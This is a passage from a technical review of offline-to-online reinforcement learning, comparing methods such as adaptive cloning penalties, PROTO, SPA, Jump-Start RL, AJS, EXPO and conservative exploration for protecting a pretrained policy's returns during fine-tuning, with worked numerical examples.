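$$\Delta\alpha = K_P\,(R_{\text{avg}} - R_{\text{target}}) + K_D\max(0,\, R_{\text{avg}} - R_{\text{current}}).$$

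$R_{\text{current}}$ is the latest return and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is a moving average of returns. The target is 1.05 on a scale where an expert scores about 1, and $\alpha$ stays between 0 and 0.4. The first term loosens the constraint while the average is below the target. The second tightens it when an episode's return falls below the average.

With hypothetical gains of $K_P = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.1$, $\alpha$ falls by 0.0045 per episode while an agent steadily scores 0.6. If the agent then scores 0.3 while its average is still 0.6, $\alpha$ rises by 0.0255.

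Zhao, Boney and colleagues first tried fixed weights on the penalty for departing from past behavior, but no single value suited every task. Keeping the offline value of 0.4 prevented sudden drops in performance but made learning very slow. Removing the penalty worked well for a hopper agent trained on random data, but the agents trained on medium and medium-expert hopper data collapsed immediately.

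They then compared the controller with the best of four fixed weights, chosen separately for each dataset. The controller matched or beat that weight on the walker datasets and was slightly worse on only two of the 12 tasks. This is good evidence for the controller, because nobody could know the best fixed weight for a new task in advance. In four hand-manipulation tasks, the agent's performance collapsed immediately without the adaptive penalty but not with it. Both versions used an ensemble of critics, so the ensemble alone did not prevent the collapse.

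The second term of the update rule responds only to below-average episodes, so noise in the returns raises the penalty. With the same invented gains, suppose returns alternate between 0.3 and 0.9 and the average stays at 0.6. The good episode lowers $\alpha$ by 0.0045 and the bad one raises it by 0.0255, so each pair adds 0.021. Within about 40 episodes, $\alpha$ would climb from zero to its ceiling, although the policy had not worsened. On a task that ends only in success or failure, the swings would be even larger.

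A lasting collapse instead lowers $\alpha$. Once both the average and the latest return have fallen to 0.1, the second term is zero and the first lowers $\alpha$ by 0.0095 per episode, about twice as fast as at a score of 0.6. The controller reacts to a sudden fall, but after a lasting one it treats an agent that has lost its skill the same as one that never had it. It can also react late, because the return is known only at the end of an episode. With several updates per step, the policy can be updated thousands of times during a 1,000-step episode before the controller can respond.

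The target return can also be hard to set. Zhao, Boney and colleagues took it from an expert agent, which may not be available for a real task. They also tried setting it to the highest possible reward per step times the episode length. This worked about equally well on the walker but was less stable on the hopper medium-expert data, because a higher target loosens the penalty faster.

### Staying close to the previous policy

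All the penalties so far compare the policy with recorded actions. PROTO compares it with an earlier version of itself. At update $k$, it looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q^{k}(s,a) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\right],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the previous policy. The first comparison is with the pretrained policy, so the agent initially stays close to it. In practice, $\pi_k$ is a slowly updated average of earlier policies, and $\alpha$ falls steadily over time.

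Small updates can still add up to a large change in the policy. In the first example, a weight of 0.25 keeps the chosen action at 0.2 while the penalty is measured from the recorded action, 0. If the penalty is instead measured from the previous choice, the action after $k$ updates is $1 - 0.8^k$, which approaches 1.

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action with a fixed anchor | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
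| Action with a moving anchor | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| True value with a moving anchor | −0.01 | −0.004 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.35 |

No step is longer than 0.2, but by the fifth update the policy is worse than pure imitation, and after ten it is further from the data than a fixed anchor allowed at a weight of 4. The moving anchor gives the agent time to correct the critic, but if the agent doesn't correct it soon enough, the policy still ends up near the critic's mistaken optimum.

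The same accumulation can make learning more stable. Applying PROTO's update repeatedly with a constant $\alpha$ gives

$$\pi_k(a|s) \propto \pi_0(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}Q^{j}(s,a)\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the pretrained policy. The policy depends on the sum of all the critics so far, so an action that one critic overrates and the next underrates gains little. An action that every critic overrates keeps gaining.

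Li, Hu and colleagues prove a bound with the same property:

$$\text{largest shortfall after } k \text{ updates} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(E_k + \frac{2\,v^{\alpha}_{\max}}{k+1}\right).$$

The shortfall is the gap between the optimal value of an action and its value under the current policy. $E_k$ is the critic's largest average error for any state and action, with each average taken over all updates so far. $v^{\alpha}_{\max}$ is at least the highest possible return. Li, Hu and colleagues suggest that the average error may shrink toward zero by the law of large numbers. That is plausible for random errors but less so for a critic that consistently overrates the same untried action. The second term also shrinks slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and nonnegative rewards, it alone exceeds the whole range of possible returns for roughly the first 400 updates, so the bound can't rule out an early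 dip in performance.

In the main ablation, Li, Hu and colleagues fixed the anchor at the pretrained policy and kept the same decline in $\alpha$. The moving anchor performed better overall. In AntMaze, PROTO succeeded about as often as the other methods but reached the goal in fewer steps. Across the methods they compared, policies that moved further from the pretrained one tended to perform better, and PROTO improved further with settings that let it move faster.

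This correlation doesn't justify loosening the constraint as fast as possible. A policy has to change to improve, so successful agents will usually have changed more by the end, and final scores don't show any performance they lost during fine-tuning. PROTO lost performance when Wang and colleagues started from near-optimal policies.

*Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2023) applies a similar idea to TD3. Luo and colleagues argue that constraining the policy to the offline data can be too conservative for fast online learning. Their method, TD3-C, maximizes the critic's value but keeps each new action within a set distance of the action chosen by the target policy, a copy that trails behind the current policy. They expected TD3-C to be less conservative than TD3+BC and more robust than plain TD3, which has no safeguard against the kind of policy collapse seen in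 the hopper experiments.

The distance limit applies only to the gap between the current policy and the target policy, so it restricts how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move. If the current policy stays 0.1 ahead and the target closes 0.5 percent of the gap at each update, the target moves by 0.0005 per update, or 0.5 in 1,000 updates. These figures are approximate because the program averages network weights rather than actions.

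### Adjusting caution state by state

A single weight applies the same caution in every state, although a policy trained offline usually performs better in some states than in others. FamO2O uses its family of policies to set the balance separately in each state. *State Proficiency-Based Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that turns TD3+BC's cloning penalty on or off in each state.

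Their method, SPA, keeps the penalty where the policy seems to do well and removes it elsewhere. The test has two parts:

1. The critic must rate the current policy's action at least as highly as a reference policy's action. For states from the offline data, the reference is the pretrained policy. For states from online data, it is the best policy so far.
2. The rating must also be at least as high as a separate estimate of the state's average value. This check is meant to catch actions that the critic overrates.

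For example, suppose the critic assigns a value of 0.7 to the current action, 0.6 to the pretrained policy's action and 0.8 to the best policy's action, and the average value is 0.65. In this case, SPA applies the penalty if the state comes from the offline data but not if it comes from the online data. In nine locomotion tasks, SPA applied the penalty to 33 to 63 percent of offline samples and 29 to 35 percent of online samples.

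After 300,000 online steps on 12 locomotion datasets, SPA's average score had risen from 58 to 95, and FamO2O's from 53 to 66. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the state-dependent rules, because FamO2O was built on IQL and SPA on TD3+BC. On the random walker data, SPA's score fell from 4 to 0, which Li, Xiao and colleagues attribute to critic values that had already exploded during offline training.

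Their most informative experiment applied the penalty to randomly chosen samples, at the same overall rate as SPA. On nine datasets, this version reached about 95 percent of SPA's total score. Most of the remaining difference came from one half-cheetah dataset, where SPA scored 92 and the random version 60. On the other eight, SPA was ahead by only 2.5 points on average. The rate of the penalty seems to matter more than which samples receive it, at least on these tasks.

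This may be because SPA often misclassifies states. Li, Xiao and colleagues estimated the true values on one walker dataset by running the policies and recording their returns. Of the samples SPA classified as good, 60 percent were good, and it identified only 52 percent of all the good samples. It therefore removed the penalty from nearly half the samples where the policy was already doing well. Removing it is especially risky if the critic underestimates a good action's value, because the policy can then abandon that action.

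### Tuning and noisy returns

All these methods have settings that affect how quickly the policy can change, and many of them respond to returns only indirectly, through the critic.

| Method | Settings to choose | Effect of noisy or delayed returns |
|---|---|---|
| AWAC | λ | An error of λ in the advantage changes an action's weight by a factor of 2.7 |
| IQL | τ and β | Critic errors change the weights, though the published code caps them at 100 |
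| Decaying penalty | Start, end and duration | No effect on the schedule, which keeps loosening even during a collapse |
| Return-driven penalty | Target return, two gains and the averaging method | Noise tightens the penalty, and delay postpones the response |
| PROTO | Strength of the penalty, how fast it declines, and speed of the anchor | Random critic errors partly cancel, while persistent ones add up |
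| TD3-C | Allowed distance from the target policy | A wrong critic can keep moving the policy in the wrong direction |
| SPA | Strength of the penalty when it is on | Critic errors misclassify states, and a lucky episode could make a poor policy the reference |

Delayed feedback can cause problems even when the schedule ignores returns. If a robot fails only at the end of a long episode, the critic's one-step targets carry the effect of that failure back to earlier actions gradually. Meanwhile, a decaying penalty or a moving anchor gives the policy more freedom to follow values that don't yet reflect the failure.

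Tuning is also harder on real equipment than in these experiments. Nair and colleagues set λ by hand, to 0.3 for manipulation and 1 for locomotion, and list the choice of constraint strength as a limitation. Learning λ automatically would require the model of past behavior that AWAC was designed to avoid. Zhao, Boney and colleagues chose their controller's gains by a grid search on two of the tasks they later reported results for. For the hand-manipulation tasks, they multiplied the gains and the starting penalty by 20. PROTO performed well over a wide range of settings in simulation, but a user with a single robot can't repeat the first hour of fine-tuning to check whether a setting would have caused a collapse.

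## Keeping the pretrained policy as guide or fallback

The methods that let the policy move further from past behavior keep training the pretrained policy itself, so a bad stretch of learning can destroy it. An alternative is to freeze a copy of it and train a second policy, the learner, alongside. Learning can't damage the frozen copy, but the copy protects performance only while it is choosing the actions. Performance therefore depends on the rule for choosing which policy acts. Warm-start RL uses the simplest rule, in which the frozen policy acts for the first 5,000 steps and the learner acts from then on.

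### Handing over partway through an episode

In Jump-Start RL (JSRL), Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, let the pretrained policy begin each episode and the learner finish it. They call the pretrained policy the guide. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the guide alone to find how many steps, $H_1$, it takes on average to complete the task.
2. Divide those steps into $n$ equal stages. At first, the guide acts for $H_1 - H_1/n$ steps and the learner takes over for the rest of the episode.
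3. Train the learner on the new data and test the combined policy at regular intervals.
4. When the moving average of the test results comes close enough to the best earlier average, move the hand-over $H_1/n$ steps earlier. Continue until the learner controls the whole episode.

If the guide takes 50 steps to insert a peg and there are ten stages, the learner first takes over after 45 steps, then after 40, and so on. It begins close to the reward and works back toward the start. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as replacing the task's starting states with easier ones. The guide reaches those states by acting, so the method can be used on a real robot, which can't be placed in an arbitrary state.

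Uchendu and colleagues designed JSRL to speed up exploration, and it doesn't always protect returns early in fine-tuning. If an untrained learner controls the last five steps of a peg insertion, nearly every early attempt fails, including those the guide would have completed. Having the guide hand over control late is much safer when rewards arrive throughout the episode. In a 1,000-step run where every step offers the same possible reward, a learner that controls the last 100 steps puts at most a tenth of the return at risk.

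### What the guide has to know

The theory behind JSRL starts from a task called a combination lock. The agent has to choose the right action at every step, and after a single mistake it can no longer earn a reward. With 20 steps and two actions per step, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. Exploration methods that act randomly until they find a reward therefore need a number of samples that grows exponentially with episode length.

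A guide removes this problem if it reaches the states that the best policy would visit. Leaving out a mapping from states to features, the assumption is

$$\max_{s,h}\ \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_h^{\pi^g}(s)} \le C,$$

where $d_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi^g$ is the guide. A guide that picks the right action 90 percent of the time at each step opens the 20-step lock in only 12 percent of episodes. It still reaches the last correct state 13.5 percent of the time, so $C$ is only 7.4. A guide that gets the first 19 steps right and always fails at the last one never earns a reward, yet its $C$ is 1.

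The assumption concerns states only, so it is weaker than the usual requirement in offline learning that the data also contain the best policy's actions. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of length $H$ and $T$ samples, the learned policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most of order

$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}\,A}{T^{1/2}}.$$

The proof covers a simplified version of JSRL that learns one time step per stage. It bounds the quality of the resulting policy but not the returns during learning.

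### When a guide helps

Uchendu and colleagues tested JSRL on the six AntMaze datasets, using IQL for both the offline and online phases. They also tried a version that picks the hand-over step at random in each episode. The table gives average scores after a million online steps, with 20 runs per dataset.

| Offline transitions | IQL alone | JSRL in stages | JSRL with random hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
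| 1,000 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 30 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 27 | 69 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 78 | 84 | 78 |

The gain is largest with 100,000 transitions. With the full datasets, the whole six-point gain comes from one small maze, where the score rose from 53 to 89. On the three Adroit tasks with full data, JSRL averaged 30, below plain IQL's 41.

These scores come from learners with newly initialized networks. When the learner started as a copy of the guide, JSRL in stages averaged only 25 on the mazes with 100,000 transitions, about the same as IQL alone. Much of the benefit at that dataset size therefore depended on starting with new networks. The comparison didn't include a newly initialized learner without a guide, so we can't tell how much the guide contributed.

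In a simulated grasping task, the guide imitated 20 demonstrations and picked up the requested object only 5 percent of the time. JSRL reached 54 percent, while the best competing method reached 44 percent. With 20,000 demonstrations, both reached 55 percent. A poor guide can evidently be useful, as the theory predicts, but it has to visit the right places. Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge that a guide standing still in a maze could make learning slower than random exploration.

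### Handing over by estimated performance

Wang and colleagues adapted JSRL to reduce the performance dip. They trained the guide with InAC and the learner with SAC, and found that the results depended heavily on the tolerance in JSRL's hand-over test. This tolerance is how far a result may fall below the earlier best and still pass. A small tolerance worked better for near-optimal starting policies, and a large one for mediocre policies. Finding the right value would require repeated trials on the real system.

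The tolerance matters partly because returns are noisy. Suppose an agent's returns average 80 with a standard deviation of 20, and JSRL averages them over five episodes. These averages have a standard deviation of about 9, so a lucky one might reach 98. With zero tolerance, only about 2 percent of later averages would be high enough to continue the hand-over, so it would stall even though the policy was no worse. With a tolerance of 10 percent, about 18 percent would be high enough.

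Automatic Jump-Start (AJS), Wang and colleagues' algorithm, replaces the moving average with fitted Q evaluation. This method trains a separate critic, $F$, to estimate the return of the combined policy. In its targets, the next action comes from the guide during the first $h$ steps of an episode and from the learner afterwards. The performance estimate is the average over the starting states $D_0$ in the dataset,

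$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{s_0\in D_0}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\big[F(s_0,a)\big],$$

where $\pi_h$ is the combined policy. AJS records this estimate before fine-tuning and updates it as new data arrive. After each episode, if the current estimate is at least as high as the initial one, AJS shortens the guide's part by

$$\Delta = \frac{2T}{J},$$

where $T$ is the maximum episode length and $J$ is the planned number of episodes. With 1,000 steps per episode and 500 episodes, $\Delta$ is 4. The learner could then take over completely after 250 episodes, halfway through fine-tuning, but only if every comparison succeeded.

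Wang and colleagues tested AJS on three simulated bodies with three datasets each and ran every combination 15 times. AJS's worst early losses were slightly larger than those of InAC, the cautious offline algorithm, but it improved more by the end. It improved about as much as SAC, with much smaller losses along the way. JSRL with zero tolerance lost slightly less than AJS but improved less. Tuning the tolerance helped JSRL, but in most cases it still did no better than AJS.

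The amount of control AJS gave the learner depended on the starting policy. On the half-cheetah, the learner's share grew quickly when the guide was trained on medium-quality data, but settled at fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps when the guide was trained on expert data. AJS therefore protected the near-optimal policy largely by leaving it in control.

Wang and colleagues tried three fixed schedules for increasing the learner's role over time, each at four speeds, and all of them led to severe losses. A fixed schedule continues the hand-over even when the learner isn't ready, and an imitation penalty that decays on a timer has the same weakness.

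AJS still depends on a learned critic. If $F$ overestimates performance after the hand-over, the learner gets control too early. The published rule can only shorten the guide's part, so the guide can't regain control if the learner later gets worse. AJS also keeps training the guide with InAC, so the original policy is lost unless the operator stores a separate copy. AJS was tested only on locomotion tasks, where mistakes late in an episode do little harm.

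### Letting the critic choose each action

Policy expansion (PEX), which lost performance in Wang and colleagues' comparison, chooses randomly between the fixed policy's action and the learner's at every step, with probabilities determined by the critic. Imitation-bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL) uses a policy trained on demonstrations as its fixed policy and takes whichever action has the higher estimated value.

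Suppose the fixed policy proposes an action worth 0.8 and the learner proposes one worth 0.3. A correct critic estimates those values exactly, while a wrong critic estimates 0.6 and 0.9. If the odds follow SAC's formula with entropy parameter $\tau$, the results are:

| Rule | Chance of the learner's action, correct critic | Average true value | Chance of the learner's action, wrong critic | Average true value |
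|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds with τ = 1 | 38% | 0.61 | 57% | 0.51 |
| Odds with τ = 0.1 | 1% | 0.80 | 95% | 0.32 |
| Highest estimate | 0% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.30 |

A rule that strongly favors the action the critic rates higher works best when the critic is right, but it does the most damage when the critic is wrong. Choosing between the actions with more even odds limits that damage, but it also picks the bad action more than a third of the time when the critic is right.

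Occasionally using the fixed policy helps correct the critic, because each trial provides evidence about that policy's action. This works less well for skills that take many steps. In the second row, a robot with a wrong critic would use the fixed policy about 5 percent of the time, so it would almost never follow that policy for ten steps in a row. If a grasp pays off only when the robot completes all ten steps, these isolated trials may never reveal its value.

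IBRL also uses the higher of the two estimates in the critic's targets, so in the example, the mistaken 0.9 would pass back to earlier states. Taking the higher of two noisy estimates also adds an upward bias, the opposite of the bias from taking an ensemble's minimum. The critic's errors do tend to be smaller for the fixed policy's proposals, since these usually resemble actions in the data.

### Correcting the old policy within a limit

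Residual policy learning trains a second policy to adjust the pretrained policy's actions instead of replacing them. EXPO, the algorithm Dong and colleagues used for most of their experiments, adds a strict limit to the adjustment. Their version works as follows:

1. Sample $N$ actions from the pretrained base policy.
2. For each action $a$, sample an edit $\hat{a}$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ from a small edit policy.
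3. Use the critic to rate the $N$ original actions and the $N$ edited actions, $a+\hat{a}$.
4. Carry out the action with the highest estimate.

The critic's targets use the same choice. The edit policy is trained to raise the critic's estimate of the edited action's value, with a bonus for varied edits.

If the base policy proposes 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the edited action must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Even if the critic greatly overrates an action of 2.0, the agent can't take it. But the agent still takes the allowed action that the critic rates highest, so within this range EXPO can make the same mistakes as IBRL. With $N = 8$ there are 16 candidates. If they were equally good and the critic's errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate would be about 1.8 standard deviations too high on average. The errors for such similar actions are probably correlated, which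 makes the bias smaller.

A limit on each edit doesn't limit the total loss to the same degree. For a base policy with one fixed action per state, and without discounting, the total loss is

$$V^{\text{base}}(s_0) - V^{\text{edited}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[V^{\text{base}}(s_t) - Q^{\text{base}}(s_t,\tilde{a}_t)\big],$$

where $\tilde{a}_t$ is the edited action, the values are the true ones, and the average runs over the states that the edited policy visits. Each term is the cost of one edit if the base policy took over immediately afterwards. If no edit costs more than 0.01, an episode of 50 steps loses at most 0.5, which is still half the return on a task with a reward of 1.

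Even a small edit can also do a lot of harm. A peg that arrives a millimetre to one side may catch on the rim of the hole. Small edits can add up, too. A gripper allowed to deviate by 2 mm per command can be 10 cm off course after 50 commands if it always deviates by the full amount in the same direction and the base policy doesn't steer it back.

A tight limit also restricts improvement. Small edits to a slow but reliable way of inserting the peg may never lead to a faster but very different one. A larger $\beta$ makes the faster way easier to reach, but it also widens the range of actions for which the critic's estimates can be wrong.

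### A budget for bad episodes

Conservative exploration offers a guarantee on return. It originated in bandit problems, where each round is a single choice. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), for example, a company already has a strategy with known expected rewards, and the learning algorithm must not fall too far behind it. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to tasks with many steps.

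For tasks divided into episodes, their condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j} \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b} \qquad \text{for every } k,$$

where $V^{\pi_j}$ is the expected return of the policy used in episode $j$ and $\pi_b$ is the baseline, here the pretrained policy. The agent may fall behind the baseline by a fraction $\alpha$ in total.

Suppose the baseline earns 100 per episode and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The agent must then average at least 90, so each baseline episode adds 10 to a budget for exploration.

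| Episode | Policy | Expected return | Total so far | Required total | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Baseline | 100 each | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 10 | New | 0 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 11 | Baseline | 100 | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |

Nine baseline episodes offset one that is worth zero, and four offset one worth 50. After 90 baseline episodes, the agent could run ten worthless episodes in a row and still satisfy the condition. The guarantee therefore allows a very bad episode, or a long series of them, if the agent has built up enough margin beforehand.

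A new policy's return isn't known in advance, so the algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate based on the data so far. At the start of each episode, it proposes an optimistic policy, one that would do best if the uncertain parts of the task turned out favorably. It then checks whether the budget would cover a return as low as the pessimistic estimate. If so, it runs the new policy, and otherwise it runs the baseline. With almost no data, the pessimistic estimate is close to zero, so even an excellent new policy can run only after about nine baseline episodes. Later, each episode of a policy that reliably returns 120 adds 30 to the budget.

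Garcelon and colleagues rely on several assumptions:

- The task has a finite number of known states and actions, which lets the algorithm build a model with confidence intervals.
- Rewards are never negative. A crash that costs 200 points would need 29 baseline episodes to pay for it in the example.
- The baseline's performance is known, perhaps from past operation. The algorithm can estimate it instead, but then becomes more cautious.
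- In tasks that run continuously, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other under any policy. This rules out permanent damage.

The guarantee holds with high probability and covers expected returns, not the rewards the agent actually receives. Garcelon and colleagues rejected a condition on actual rewards as impossible, because even the best policy can violate it through bad luck.

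They tested the continuous version on a stock-keeping problem in which the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs, their algorithm always met the condition, while an unrestricted version violated it for a significant part of the first 15,000 steps. Their algorithm learned more slowly at first, especially when $\alpha$ was small. The baseline was within about 6 percent of the optimum, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a poor starting policy.

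*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes this kind of condition from a constrained Markov decision process. Conservative exploration limits how much reward the agent loses while learning, whereas a constrained process can limit signals unrelated to reward, such as contact force. A robot could therefore keep its reward loss within the allowed limit while repeatedly exceeding its force limit.

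### A minimum for every episode

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, replace the cumulative budget with a minimum for each episode. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs must satisfy

$$V^{\pi_k} \ge \gamma_{\min} \qquad \text{for every episode } k.$$

The agent can't use good episodes to make up for a bad one. The StepMix algorithm uses policies that follow the baseline for the first $h$ steps and an optimistic policy afterwards, much as JSRL does. It calculates a pessimistic estimate for each hand-over step and finds the earliest step whose estimate still meets the minimum.

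To use the remaining margin, StepMix mixes in the policy that hands over one step earlier. Suppose the minimum is 90, and the pessimistic estimates are 96 for a hand-over after three steps and 84 for one after two. The share of the riskier policy is

$$\rho = \frac{96-90}{96-84} = 0.5,$$

which brings the mixture's pessimistic estimate to exactly 90. If no candidate meets the minimum, StepMix runs the baseline.

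EpsMix, a simpler version, randomly chooses between the baseline and the optimistic policy at the start of each episode. If the baseline has an expected return of 100 and the pessimistic estimate for the optimistic policy is zero, EpsMix would run the optimistic policy in one episode out of ten. The expected return across episodes is still 90, but in an episode that runs the optimistic policy it may be zero.

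StepMix avoids this problem, but its guarantee also covers only expected return. If the baseline always succeeds on a task that gives a reward of 1 for success, a minimum expected return of 0.9 still allows a policy that fails in one episode out of ten.

In the theory, this stricter guarantee adds a term to the usual regret bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes but grows quickly as the permitted loss shrinks. Part of the term is proportional to $1/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the permitted loss (the baseline's return minus the minimum allowed return), so halving $\kappa$ quadruples that part.

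Li, Huang and colleagues also analyze a baseline learned from an offline dataset, which is closer to fine-tuning a pretrained policy. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their theorem calls for

$$\frac{H^5SA}{\bar\kappa^2}$$

recorded episodes, where $\bar\kappa$ is half the margin between the behavior policy's return and the minimum. For a small task with 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a margin of 2 out of a possible return of 10, this is 50 million episodes. In their own test, 5,000 or 8,000 were enough, but that task had only five states, five actions and three steps. Neither StepMix nor EpsMix violated the minimum in their main experiments on tasks of the same size, while an unrestricted algorithm did so early on. A robot with camera images has far too many states for this kind of calculation.

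### Calling the old policy in unfamiliar states

A pretrained policy's test score measures how well it performs from states it reaches itself. If the learner acts first, the pretrained policy may have to take over in a state it would never have reached and that its training data don't contain. Its actions there can be poor, and the learner may already have made a loss unavoidable.

Garcelon and colleagues point out that running the baseline may therefore not rebuild the budget right away. Suppose a heating controller normally earns 1 point per hour and the condition requires an average of 0.9. After a failed experiment leaves the building cold, the baseline might earn only 0.5 per hour for 20 hours while it warms the rooms. The budget then falls by another 8 points even though the baseline is in control. Earning those points back takes 80 hours of normal operation.

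The order in which the policies act determines whether this problem arises. In JSRL, AJS and StepMix, the old policy acts first, so it reaches only states that its own actions lead to. Choosing one policy for the whole episode also avoids the problem, as long as each episode begins in a familiar state. The problem can arise in PEX, IBRL and EXPO because they consult the old policy after the learner has influenced the state. It can also arise with a recovery policy that takes over when a cost critic predicts danger, and that policy has to act when a mistake would do the most harm.

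An engineer could test a fallback in simulation by letting the learner act for a random number of steps, switching to the old policy, and recording the return from there. If the old policy usually scores 90 but only 40 after such a switch, it offers much less protection than its usual score suggests. The engineer would need to repeat the test during fine-tuning because the learner keeps reaching new states. Training the fallback on those states could improve it, but the original tests would not cover the retrained policy, so the operator would have to keep the old copy and test the new version separately.

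## Matching the method to the starting policy and dataset

Warm-start RL (WSRL) keeps the pretrained policy and discards the offline data, while RLPD keeps the data and starts with an untrained policy. Published results differ on which works better, and the answer depends on the task. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared both on D4RL tasks. WSRL did far better in a large AntMaze, and RLPD did far better on the Adroit task of moving a ball.

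One explanation, published at ICML 2026, is that fine-tuning should preserve whichever has the higher average return, the offline policy or the dataset. In the maze, about 10 percent of the recorded episodes reached the goal, while a policy pretrained on them with Cal-QL succeeded about 25 percent of the time. On the ball task, all 36 recorded episodes succeeded, but the Cal-QL policy succeeded only 1 percent of the time. Discarding the policy hurts the agent more in the maze, while discarding the data hurts it more on the ball task.

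Let $J(\pi_0)$ be the pretrained policy's expected return and $J(\pi_D)$ the dataset's average return. Li and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Comparison | What to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | $J(\pi_0) > J(\pi_D)$ | The pretrained policy |
| Comparable | $J(\pi_0) \approx J(\pi_D)$ | Either |
| Inferior | $J(\pi_0) < J(\pi_D)$ | The dataset |

### Stability and plasticity

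The framework borrows two terms from research on continual learning. Stability means keeping what the agent already has, and plasticity means being able to improve. If $J^*_{\text{off}}$ is the larger of $J(\pi_0)$ and $J(\pi_D)$, and $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_N$ are the policies over the course of fine-tuning, then

$$\text{Stability} = \min_n J(\pi_n) - J^*_{\text{off}}, \qquad \text{Plasticity} = \max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n),$$

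$$\max_n J(\pi_n) = J^*_{\text{off}} + \text{Stability} + \text{Plasticity}.$$

The last line is an identity that holds for every possible learning curve, because the minimum and $J^*_{\text{off}}$ both cancel. It can't be used to predict which method will perform best, so only experiments can support the theory.

The definitions also differ from the everyday meaning of the words. If the agent in the earlier example, which began at 60, fell to 10 and reached 95, had a dataset that averaged 40, its best performance would break down as 60 − 50 + 85, where 85 is its plasticity. An agent that rose smoothly from 60 to 95 would have a plasticity of only 35, because the formula counts recovery from a dip as improvement. An agent that fell from 60 to 10 and stayed there would still have a plasticity of 50.

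Stability can also be very low before fine-tuning begins, in which case it mostly measures how badly pretraining went. On the ball task, stability is at most −0.99 from the start because the data score 1 and the policy scores 0.01.

### Predictions in 63 settings

Li and colleagues combined 21 D4RL datasets with three pretraining methods: Cal-QL, plain imitation, and ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC. For each of these 63 settings, they fine-tuned for 500,000 steps with 10 random seeds per method. They tried two ways of preserving the policy and two ways of preserving the data:

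- a warm-up of 5,000 steps with the frozen policy
- the offline algorithm's penalty, applied to online data only
- offline data in half of each batch
- the same data mixture after resetting the networks to random weights

They then compared the better method from each pair over the last 50,000 steps, or over earlier steps for the two tasks that nearly every method eventually solved.

| Regime | Preserving the policy won | No clear difference | Preserving the data won |
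|---|---|---|---|
| Superior (32 settings) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Comparable (8) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Inferior (23) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The framework's predictions were correct in 45 settings and off by one category in 15. In the other 3, the opposite approach did better. Always choosing to preserve the policy would have been correct in 27 settings, and always choosing to preserve the data would have been correct in 25. The framework predicted poorly in the comparable regime, though the two approaches differed by less than 0.1 in six of the eight settings in that regime.

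Part of this accuracy may come from the type of task. Preserving the policy worked best in 22 of the 36 locomotion settings, and preserving the data worked best in 18 of the 27 settings with sparse rewards. A rule based only on task type would therefore have been right 40 times, although one could choose that rule only after seeing the results. Comparing returns is more useful for the nine exceptions, where the policy was stronger on a sparse-reward task or the data were stronger on a locomotion task. The framework predicted seven of these correctly.

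The number of correct predictions also depends on the margin within which two returns count as comparable. Li and colleagues used 0.05. With a margin of 0.1, the number falls to 37, because many more settings count as comparable but still have a clear winner. The framework also gives no rule for choosing between the two methods in a pair, whereas the experiment used the better one, chosen after the results were known.

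### Other criteria and the critic's errors

Actual returns predicted the winner better than three alternative measures. One of these compared the pretrained critic's values on the dataset with the recorded returns. Its predictions were right in only 32 settings and wrong in 19. By this measure the policy was better than the data in 46 settings, compared with 32 by actual returns, so the errors probably came from overestimated values.

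Another criterion used the return of an imitation policy in place of the dataset's average return, and was right 26 times. It classed 35 settings as comparable, but 29 of those had a clear winner. For the sparse-reward tasks, Li and colleagues also tried measures of partial progress, such as distance to the goal. These were right in 16 of 27 settings, compared with 21 for plain returns. (The paper's summary table gives 65 percent for the progress measures, but 16 of 27 is 59 percent.)

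Li and colleagues also tracked the critic's errors after Cal-QL pretraining. In one example, where the data were stronger than the policy, they fine-tuned with a warm-up but no offline data. The temporal-difference loss on the old data rose above 1,000 within 100,000 steps, and the critic's values on that data diverged. In another example, where the policy was stronger, the loss under the same fine-tuning peaked near 100 and the values did not diverge. The pattern was similar in other settings. In both examples, the loss on newly collected data was lower with the warm-up than with offline replay.

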